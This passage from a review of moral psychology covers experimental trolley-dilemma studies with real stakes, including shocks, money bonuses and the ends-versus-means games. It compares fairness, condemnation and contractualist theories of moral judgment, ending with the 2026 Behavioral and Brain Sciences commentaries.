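The first study also varied how close participants had to get to the person they shocked, which had no significant effect. This fits Bago's evidence that people object to force rather than touch, since pressing a button on someone's shoulder takes hardly any force.

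After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third changed their decision, mainly to spread the pain evenly. Over the two rounds, their options came to this:

| Choices in the two rounds | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect both times | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirect once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never redirect | 0 | 2 | 4 |

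Someone who redirected the first shock to the single person and then let the pair take the second caused one more shock in total so that everyone would get one. A utilitarian would do this only if a second shock hurt the single person more than twice as much as a first shock hurt anyone else. Someone who did nothing at first and then redirected the second shock seems to have switched from deontology to utilitarianism, but she too may have wanted everyone to get the same number of shocks.

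Bostyn reports that a participant's first decision "told us nothing" about the second, although two-thirds of participants made the same choice both times. Both can be true when one option is popular. If 80% of people redirected the shock each time and their two choices were unrelated, 68% would still make the same choice twice.

The reasons people gave were just as varied. Some said that it was better for one person to suffer than two, and others that they would not actively harm anyone. One participant spared the single person because she was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the pair had each other. Another said that "fate has decided who was sitting where" and did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. The first of these two was comparing how much the shocks would hurt, as a utilitarian would, and the second wanted to avoid responsibility. A researcher who saw only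 their choices would count both as deontological, along with the people who refused to cause harm. People may also revise their reasons afterwards, as Cushman's respondents perhaps did.

### Losing money instead of lives

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants faced 15 arrangements, with up to five bonuses on each track, and knew that some of the decisions would be carried out. They had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those hypothetical answers had some predictive value, since participants who had consistently chosen the option with fewer deaths were more likely to choose the option with fewer lost bonuses.

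Most participants minimised the losses. In the six arrangements with different numbers of bonuses on the two tracks and at least one on each, 83% of participants with weaker "dark" personality traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and 90% of those with stronger ones chose the smaller loss every time. These figures are far above the 36% who told Sheskin and Baumard that John must throw the switch. Part of the difference comes from asking what people would do instead of what is required. Many people are probably also willing to add up dollars but unwilling to decide whether to kill by adding up lives.

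### Six games about ends and means

Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, tested whether people who put outcomes first in one situation also do so in others. They gave 548 participants, mostly German students, six games in which the better outcome required doing something objectionable. Four of the games were based on a choice between giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer and giving €2 to another participant. When giving to the charity required nothing objectionable, 93% chose it, and the researchers excluded the rest.

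| Game | What the better outcome required | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Paying €2 to a partner who would then give €20 to the charity, instead of giving it €15 directly | 20% |
| Trolley | Moving a donation that would save one tuberculosis patient so that it saved three others | 22% |
| Group donation | Giving €2 to an outsider instead of supporting a donation that others had already cancelled | 32% |
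| Rule-following | Walking a figure through red lights on a screen, to keep more of one's own money | 37% |
| Lying | Telling another participant a lie that lost them €2 and sent €15 to the charity | 39% |
| Statement | Declaring anonymously, "I support the destruction of the environment", to send €15 to the charity | 44% |

Few of these refusals were mistakes. When the researchers changed the games so that the honest or decent act also produced the better outcome, 88% to 96% of a separate group chose it.

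The trolley game used real donations to tuberculosis patients in India. The choice was imaginary for half of the participants and had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect for the others. In the first group 21% refused the sacrifice, compared with 24% in the second, which is not a reliable difference. Real stakes therefore raised the rate of sacrifice with mice, lowered it with meals and did not reliably change it with tuberculosis patients.

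Refusing in one game barely predicted refusing in another. The trolley game had a correlation of 0.16 with the lying game and of 0.06 or less with the other four, and no two games had a correlation above 0.19. The number of times each person refused also shows little connection between the choices. The last column of the table gives the distribution expected if each person's six choices were unrelated, given how often people refused in each game.

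| Refusals out of six | Participants (rounded) | If choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| One | 27% | 28% |
| Two or three | 50% | 55% |
| Four or more | 10% | 9% |

Only 10% of people always chose the better outcome, about as many as chance would produce. If the sample had contained separate groups of committed consequentialists and committed rule-followers, many more people would be in the top and bottom rows.

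Carelessness can't easily explain this, because the same people were consistent elsewhere. In games where they divided money between themselves and others, those who gave more to charity also trusted other players more (a correlation of 0.20) and repaid them more (0.31 and 0.38 on two measures). But their generosity was unrelated to their choice in the trolley game. Those who refused to move the donation gave away €6.50 of their €20 on average, and those who moved it gave 13 cents more.

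### What the evaluators said

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper. David Hugh-Jones scored it 70 out of 100 and Valerio Capraro scored it 85. Hugh-Jones found the results credible but questioned whether economic games are the best way to study people's ethical views. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, thought that the trolley game might misrepresent Kant's ethics and that the apparent instability might depend on which dilemmas the researchers picked.

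Both of Capraro's points seem right. Kant forbade using people merely as means, but the patient who loses treatment in the trolley game isn't used for anything, since the money would save the other three just as well if he didn't exist. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluations, adds that handing a student €2 is not much like bribing an official, and that the lie resembles a bluff in poker. Another problem is that walking through the lights in the red-light game benefits only the player, so people who do it may simply want the money, even if those who wait may be obeying a rule.

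### Whether people are of one kind

Capraro's objection to the choice of dilemmas affects what the low correlations mean, because people may care about some moral rules more than others. Suppose two people each refuse an act whenever their objection to it is greater than *w* times the good it would do. One may object strongly to lying and weakly to bribery, and the other strongly to bribery and weakly to lying. Both would look erratic across the six games, although the first might always refuse to lie and the second might always refuse bribes.

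The games offered each temptation only once, so they can't show how steady such objections are. But people's choices in the tuberculosis game correlated at 0.50 with their answers to the ordinary trolley case, given about a week apart. That is much higher than the correlation between any two games, and it suggests that people are fairly steady about one kind of act. Bostyn's participants, who changed their choice to share out the pain, could also have been following one principle throughout.

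But if people differed much in *w*, their general concern for outcomes, those with a high *w* would refuse less often in every game, and the correlations would all be positive. They are close to zero, and some are negative. Either people hardly differ in this concern, or it isn't general and its strength depends on the situation. In both cases, it is a mistake to call someone a utilitarian or a deontologist based on her choice in a trolley problem.

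Someone who thinks people are fundamentally utilitarian can still say that everyone has the same *w* and that various rules get in its way, while an opponent can say that everyone starts from rules and makes exceptions when enough good is at stake. What most people do can't settle the matter, because it depends on which situations researchers choose. In all six of Bénabou's games, most participants chose the better outcome, while in most studies of the footbridge case, the majority refuse. Nobody has measured how often ordinary life resembles each of these situations, so we can't say which is the exception.

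## Fairness and agreement as rival explanations

If ordinary moral judgment doesn't aim at the greatest total welfare, researchers need another explanation for why people count lives in the switch case but mostly refuse to in the footbridge case. Three theories offer one. All start from the fact that people with different interests have to live together, but they differ on which problem morality solves: attracting good partners, choosing the safer side in a quarrel, or finding terms that everyone could accept.

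### Fairness and the choice of partners

Nicolas Baumard and others have proposed that morality evolved because people choose whom to cooperate with. As Sheskin and Baumard present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People gain a great deal from working together, and they can pick their partners.
2. They avoid anyone who treats others unfairly, so that person misses out on the gains.
3. Over many generations, this favoured people who cared about being fair.
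4. Their descendants therefore ask whether an act gives everyone equal access to welfare, allowing for where each person started and what each has contributed.

The theory permits John to throw the switch when all six workmen are on the tracks, because they are in much the same danger and he treats nobody unfairly by saving the larger number. It forbids pushing the man off the footbridge, because he is safe until someone pushes him into a danger that threatened other people. When the side track is empty, the theory requires John to throw the switch, because the five gain and nobody loses.

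The fairness account explains the footbridge case better than it explains why throwing the switch is optional rather than required. Suppose the six workmen don't yet know who will be on which track. Each has a five in six chance of dying if John leaves the switch alone and a one in six chance if he throws it. All of them would want him to throw it, so fairness seems to require it. The account also has trouble with diverting the trolley from one man to another. Each man's chance of dying is one in two whatever John does, yet three-quarters of Sheskin and Baumard's respondents found that diversion unacceptable.

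Baumard could reply that the man on the side track is currently safe, and that John may not take this safety away. But the man is just as safe when five people are on the main track, so by this reasoning the ordinary diversion would be wrong too. To get all the verdicts right, the theory needs some measure of how safe a person must be before it is unfair to endanger him, and Sheskin and Baumard don't give one.

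Fairness better explains several results from other kinds of study. Participants in the war dilemma spared fewer civilians when those civilians had supported the war. Conway's participants were more willing to sacrifice someone who had put the others in danger. When Bostyn's participants gave real electric shocks, many of those who changed their minds in the second round did so to spread the pain evenly. All three results make sense if people care about who deserves a burden and who has already borne one.

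### Coordinated condemnation

Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban start from the position of a bystander. A bystander who condemns a wrongdoer alone may suffer for it, but the risk is small if everyone else joins in. Bystanders therefore need signs of wrongdoing that all of them can see. They can't rely on personal loyalties or private opinions about what would be best, because these differ from one bystander to the next. On this theory, people judge acts by such public signs and are wary of doing anything that would turn everybody against them.

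Sheskin and Baumard derive the same three verdicts from this theory. Pushing a man to his death is easy to recognise as harm, so it is forbidden. Diverting a trolley among people already in danger is less likely to be condemned, so it is permitted. Saving five people without harming anyone is required.

Some of these steps are weak. Witnesses can see John throw the switch and can see who dies, so it isn't obvious why they would condemn him less than the man who pushes. Sheskin and Baumard answer that pushing violates the victim's "relative safety", but that idea comes from the fairness theory. It is also unclear why bystanders would condemn John for doing nothing when the side track is empty, since there is so little to see when someone fails to act.

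The condemnation theory better explains the effect of muscular force. People approve less of pushing a man than of dropping him through a trapdoor, even though both acts take away his safety and are therefore equally unfair. A push is a clearer sign of aggression, so bystanders would find it easier to agree to condemn it.

Sheskin and Baumard suggest testing the theories against each other using harms whose victims nobody can identify in advance. Many governments refuse to pay ransoms, knowing that some hostages will die, because paying would encourage more kidnapping. If everyone is equally likely to become a hostage, the policy is fair to everyone. On at least one version of the condemnation theory, people should still dislike the policy, because once a particular hostage dies, they can blame the government for that death.

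One of Baron's vaccine studies comes close to this test. When nobody could tell which people the vaccine would harm, it lowered everyone's risk and so was fair by Baumard's standard, but many participants still wouldn't recommend it. Their reluctance fits the condemnation theory better. It is also a problem for any theory based on agreement, because everyone who wanted to live would have agreed to the vaccine.

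### Rules and welfare sums as substitutes for a bargain

In *Resource-rational contractualism* (online 2024), Levine, Chater and colleagues propose a theory in which counting lives and following rules both have a place. They start from contractualism and hold that morality mainly serves to help people with conflicting interests reach arrangements that benefit them all. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate each case, but that would take far too much time and thought, so people use shortcuts. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and brainpower.

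People can save effort in two ways. They can settle on a standard that covers many cases instead of negotiating each one, and they can imagine a negotiation, or reuse the result of an old one, instead of holding it. Combining the two gives nine methods:

| What people settle | By negotiating | By imagining a negotiation | By reusing an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | Talking it over | Asking what the other person would agree to | Following a precedent |
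| How much each person's welfare counts | Showing anger or gratitude at how others treat them | Asking whether someone would feel undervalued | Adding up welfare with the usual weights |
| A rule | Making laws or customs | Asking "what if everybody did that?" | Obeying the rule |

Most of what psychologists call utilitarian thinking belongs in the second row, and most of what they call deontological thinking belongs in the third. A doctor who finds several injured people at the roadside may try to do the most good for them, but on this theory the weight she gives each person comes from earlier understandings about what doctors owe to patients. She gives much less weight to the same people's welfare when she is off duty and they are well.

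People can see when to make exceptions to rules because the rules stand in for agreements. In a coffee shop, a customer who received the wrong drink may go back to the front of the queue, but one who is merely in a hurry may not, even though skipping the queue could benefit both equally. According to Levine and colleagues, this is because queues are meant to share out waiting and coffee evenly, and the customer with the wrong drink has already waited.

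Baumard has also worked with Jean-Baptiste André and others on a contractualist theory in which evolution shaped people's intuitions to resemble the outcome of a bargain. Levine and colleagues are more interested in how people work out new agreements within their own lifetimes, since evolution is too slow to produce these.

To apply their theory to the trolley cases, we have to decide when the bargaining takes place. If the people already know where they are standing, neither the man on the side track in the switch case nor the man on the footbridge will agree to his own death. If they bargain before they know, each of them wants the rule that kills the fewest in both cases.

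| Case | Fairness | Condemnation | Bargain when people know their positions | Bargain before they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Required |
| Footbridge | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Empty side track | Required | Required | Required | Required |

Neither kind of bargain gives the usual verdicts in all three cases. Levine and colleagues could get closer by applying a welfare sum to the switch case and a rule against attacking people to the footbridge case. People would have good reason to agree to such a rule, because violations are easy to check and pushing a stranger hardly ever saves anyone. But Levine and colleagues also predict that people will rely less on ready-made standards when a case is unusual and the stakes are high. Both trolley cases are very unusual and a matter of life and death, so people should imagine a bargain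 in each and therefore treat the two cases alike, which most people don't.

### Where a bargain and a welfare sum differ

The Nash bargaining solution is a standard way in economics to predict what two people will agree on. For each possible agreement, economists multiply the two people's gains, measured against having no agreement. The solution is the agreement with the largest product. A utilitarian would choose the agreement with the largest sum of gains.

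Levine and colleagues give the example of dividing ten tokens between two people, here called Tom and Maria. A token is worth $1 to Tom and $2 to Maria. If they don't agree on a division, neither gets anything. If Tom receives *t* tokens, he gains *t* dollars and Maria gains 2(10 − *t*). The sum of their gains is 20 − *t*, which is largest when Tom gets no tokens. The product of their gains is 2*t*(10 − *t*), which is largest when he gets five.

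| Tom's tokens | Tom gains | Maria gains | Sum | Product | Product if Tom would get $4 without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 | Tom refuses |
| 3 | $3 | $14 | $17 | 42 | Tom refuses |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 | 10 |
| 7 | $7 | $6 | $13 | 42 | 18 |
| 10 | $10 | $0 | $10 | 0 | 0 |

Levine and colleagues are probably right that most people would find five tokens each the fairest division, but this wouldn't show that people imagine a bargain. The simple rule of sharing equally gives the same answer, and so does one kind of utilitarianism. A utilitarian who thinks that doubling a person's gain always adds the same amount of welfare will try to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the two gains. That sum is the logarithm of their product, so she will maximize the product and also choose five. Levine and colleagues reasonably assume that welfare rises roughly in proportion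 to dollars when the amounts are small, but participants may not think that way.

The last column offers a better test. Suppose Tom could have had $4 from someone else. This gives him more bargaining power, so the solution raises his share from five tokens to seven. He then gains $3 over his alternative and Maria gains $6, and no other division gives a larger product of the two gains. The $4 doesn't change how much welfare each division produces, so someone who adds up welfare would keep her answer, whatever she thinks about the value of money. So would someone who shares equally. A third person should impose the division, because otherwise even a utilitarian would have to offer Tom enough to stop him from leaving.

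People probably would not think Tom deserves seven. Levine and colleagues admit that some arrangements are acceptable under bargaining theory even though many people find them unjust, such as a worker accepting terrible pay and conditions because he has no better option. The job leaves both him and his employer better off than they would be without it, and the theory predicts low pay because his bargaining position is weak. They reply that many people are also drawn to the view that any arrangement is acceptable if both sides consent to it. Even so, the role of bargaining power most clearly distinguishes a bargain from equal sharing, and it is the part of the theory that fits moral judgment least well.

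### Painting a stranger's house blue

Agreement may also matter when someone breaks a rule. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether people allow this when the person the rule protects would have agreed. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to alter his neighbour's property, such as by painting the house blue or cutting down a tree. Hank can't ask the neighbour first.

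The researchers gave 360 people one offer each, from $100 to $1 million, or a threat to kill Hank's son. Each person judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house, and said how much Hank would owe the neighbour. Another 100 people said how much they would want for letting someone do the same things to their own property. The competing theories make different predictions:

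| If people judge by ... | Hank may accept when ... | He should pay the neighbour ... |
|---|---|---|
| a strict property rule | never | (no prediction) |
| total welfare | the offer exceeds the damage | any amount, or half regardless of the damage |
| Hank's own concern for his neighbour | the offer is large and the damage small | enough to cover the damage |
| imagined agreement | the offer is large enough to satisfy the neighbour | enough to cover the damage, or half |

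Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the amount of damage. The payments clustered around half the offer and around the cost of the damage. When the offer was too small to cover the damage, many people thought Hank should hand over the whole offer. Imagined agreement predicts this pattern, but a mixture of people who add up welfare and people who care about the neighbour could also produce it.

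A second experiment, with 163 people, dealt with the mixture. This time Hank picks Steve's name at random from the phone book, and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone else painted by mistake. Participants chose the most morally acceptable course:

| Hank should ... | Participants |
|---|---|
| accept and give some of the money to Steve | 42.3% |
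| refuse | 41.7% |
| accept and give some to both Steve and Carol | 10.4% |
| accept and keep everything | 3.7% |
| accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| accept and give some to Carol only | 0% |

A utilitarian should want the money to go where it does the most good, which is unlikely to be a homeowner with a freshly painted house. Someone moved only by concern for strangers should treat Steve and Carol alike. Most participants who wanted Hank to accept thought he owed something to Steve and nothing to Carol, presumably because only Steve's agreement was at issue. The figure for charity may be too low, because participants couldn't choose to compensate Steve and donate the rest, as a sensible utilitarian might recommend. But that can't explain the 41.7% who would turn down a million dollars to avoid repainting a house.

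Contractualism, too, has difficulty explaining the 59.7% of participants in the first experiment who rejected every act they judged, as a strict property rule would require. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them might have imagined a neighbour whom no payment would satisfy, or put a high value on rules that everyone can rely on. If so, they were reasoning about agreement. But the theory would then be compatible with almost any answer, unless a further test can separate these people from those who simply obey the rule.

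In the last two experiments, with 727 participants in all, the researchers described the neighbour either as a reasonable man who would probably agree or as an unreasonable one who would probably refuse even if he expected to be better off. More people said that Hank should paint the house and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.29. So people care what this particular neighbour would say, and not just whether he would benefit. But this doesn't show that they imagine a negotiation, because someone who believes in property rights can also think that an owner's likely consent excuses a trespass.

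Games with real payoffs give more evidence that agreement matters. In *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022) ran five preregistered online experiments with 3,636 people. They designed a game in which contractualism, consequentialism and deontology would lead to different decisions. Agreement, consent and mutual interest heavily influenced players' decisions, and also influenced moral judgments in three other settings. In *An Experimental and Computational Analysis of Agreement-based Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2023) fitted a mathematical model to choices in such a task and concluded that they could not explain the finer patterns without agreement-based reasoning.

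Agreement and total welfare often favour the same option, so only some games can separate the two explanations. Levine and colleagues illustrate imagined bargaining with a game in which two players can't communicate and win nothing unless they make the same choice. If both choose A, they get 10 and 9, and if both choose B, they get 1 and 11. They would have agreed on A, since the first player would never accept B, but A also has the larger total (19 against 12). Levine and colleagues say that in other games players didn't simply choose the largest total.

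### Trust in people who would push

If morality evolved through the choice of partners, people should prefer partners who respect others' rights and be wary of someone who would push a man off a bridge. Several studies in Western countries had found less trust in people who give utilitarian responses. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, tested this in China with a trust task. Participants received ten tokens and chose how many to invest in a partner, who received three times that number and could return as many as he liked.

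In the first experiment, 159 participants played once, read their next partner's opinion of the footbridge case, and then played with him. Some partners said it was better to save many lives than one, and others said killing was wrong even if it had good consequences. Before reading these opinions, the two groups of participants had invested almost the same amounts, 5.94 and 5.79 tokens. Afterwards, they invested 3.73 tokens in the partner who would push and 6.89 in the one who wouldn't. About a third of the gap came from greater trust in those who refused, so people were rewarding respect for rights as well as penalising its absence.

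The second experiment, with 346 participants, compared pushing the man with dropping him through a trapdoor:

| Partner's opinion | Tokens invested, trapdoor | Tokens invested, push |
|---|---|---|
| The man should not be killed | 6.42 | 7.36 |
| The man should be killed to save five | 5.18 | 3.91 |

The utilitarian response cost the partner 1.24 tokens in the trapdoor case and 3.45 in the pushing case. Baumard's theory explains why there is a penalty but not why it nearly triples, because the man loses his safety either way. Xu and colleagues explain the increase with Greene's idea that the thought of harming someone with one's own muscles sets off an emotional alarm. DeScioli and Kurzban's theory would also fit, since a push is the more obvious sign of wrongdoing.

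These differences are large, but the partners stated a principle as well as a verdict, and participants knew almost nothing else about them. In ordinary life people know more about those they deal with, so the penalty would probably be smaller. Xu and colleagues warn against applying the result outside such artificial dilemmas.

The results also don't show that partner choice produced the moral judgments. People may distrust a partner who would push because they already think pushing is wrong, and then their distrust can't explain their morality. The theory needs an independent reason why such a man makes a bad partner. For someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the story, he makes a good one, because he lowers the risk of death from five in six to one in six. He is a worse partner for his friends, who would like him to put them before five strangers, but that is a reason to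 choose loyal partners rather than fair ones.

Awad's finding that people accept more sacrifices where friends are easy to replace does not clearly support partner choice. A supporter of the theory could have predicted the opposite, since people with many alternatives can drop a partner they distrust at once.

### The commentaries of June 2026

In June 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory of Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman. In *What is Morality for?*, the commentary that bears most directly on utilitarianism, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that other theories of morality's function can be combined with limited thinking power in the same way. One is global consequentialism, which judges rules, motives and habits as well as acts by how much good they do. People who can't calculate the consequences of every act will need rules and rough calculations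 of welfare whether the goal is good consequences or agreement. Lieder and colleagues add that morality might serve several goals at once.

This brings back the claim that moral rules exist because they tended to promote welfare. Levine and colleagues rejected it, arguing that rational people wouldn't agree to an arrangement just because it maximised total benefit. But they accept that maximising total benefit over many decisions will leave most people better off. Suppose a village makes 100 decisions, each of which gives one of two neighbours $2 and costs the other $1. If each wins half the time, both end up $50 ahead, and they would both agree to a policy of maximising the total. If the same neighbour loses every time, the total still rises by $100, but he is $100 worse off and would refuse. We can therefore tell whether moral rules serve total welfare or mutual agreement only by looking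 at rules that affect people in his position.

Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory leaves out more than Levine and colleagues admit. They concede that it doesn't explain why people condemn victimless acts, or why they feel a duty towards their own children, since an infant has no bargaining power. Lloyd adds judgments about animals and future generations. A stray dog has nothing to offer in return for kind treatment, and people born 200 years from now can't punish anyone for polluting their rivers. A utilitarian can account for both cases, because the dog can suffer and the future people will have lives that go well or badly.

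Lloyd also thinks Levine and colleagues underrate what consequentialist and deontological theories can explain. They argue, for example, that a utilitarian can't easily account for a teacher who puts his pupils first at school and his parents first during the holidays. But a utilitarian could say that children are better off when each teacher concentrates on his own class, and a deontologist could say that the teacher took on a duty when he accepted the job.

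The target article already offered a partial explanation for kindness to those who can't bargain. People may extend a standard beyond the cases it was made for, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist he will never see again as politely as his regular customers. They may also be kind to the powerless because it makes a good impression on others. Either could explain some kindness to dogs, but not very well why people who think hard about animals often conclude that they owe animals more, since reflection should reveal that a standard has been applied too widely.

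Other commentators questioned the steps of the theory. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, say that it starts too late, because an agreement is of little use unless people have first found a reliable partner. Their point would make partner choice, and the trust that Xu and colleagues measured, part of a contractualist theory. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that people choose between bargaining, welfare sums and rules based only on how much mental effort they can spare. The trolley cases support this doubt, because the switch and footbridge cases are about equally complicated but people seem to treat them differently.

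In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues reply that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limits. They use them to revise the theory and discuss possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. Any extension to animals or future people will have to settle who takes part in the imagined bargain, which the original article left open. The more parties the bargain includes, and the less each knows about who they will turn out to be, the closer it comes to maximizing total welfare. Someone who has an equal chance of being any of a fixed number of creatures, and who cares only about how well her own life is likely to go, would choose whatever gives the group the highest average welfare, and therefore the highest total.
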